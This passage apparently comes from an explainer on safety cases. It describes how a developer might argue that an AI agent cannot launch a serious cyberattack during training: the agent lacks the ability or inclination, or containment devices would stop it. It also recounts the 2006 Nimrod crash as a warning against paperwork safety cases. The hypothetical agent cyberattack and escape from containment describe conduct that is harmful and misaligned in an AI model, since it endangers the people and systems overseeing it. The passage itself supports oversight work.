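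For an AI agent, the top claim might be that it cannot cause a serious cyberattack during training. The developer could support this by showing that the agent lacks the ability, that it lacks the inclination, or that the surrounding devices would stop it. Tests of sampled responses give evidence about ability and inclination, and tests of the containment give evidence about the devices. An inspector can question the assumptions behind each argument. For instance, if the developer assumed that the agents were isolated from one another, the inspector could ask how anyone had checked this and what would happen if they were not.

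A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They missed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe, although this danger had been part of the design for decades and a careful examination of the aircraft could have revealed it.
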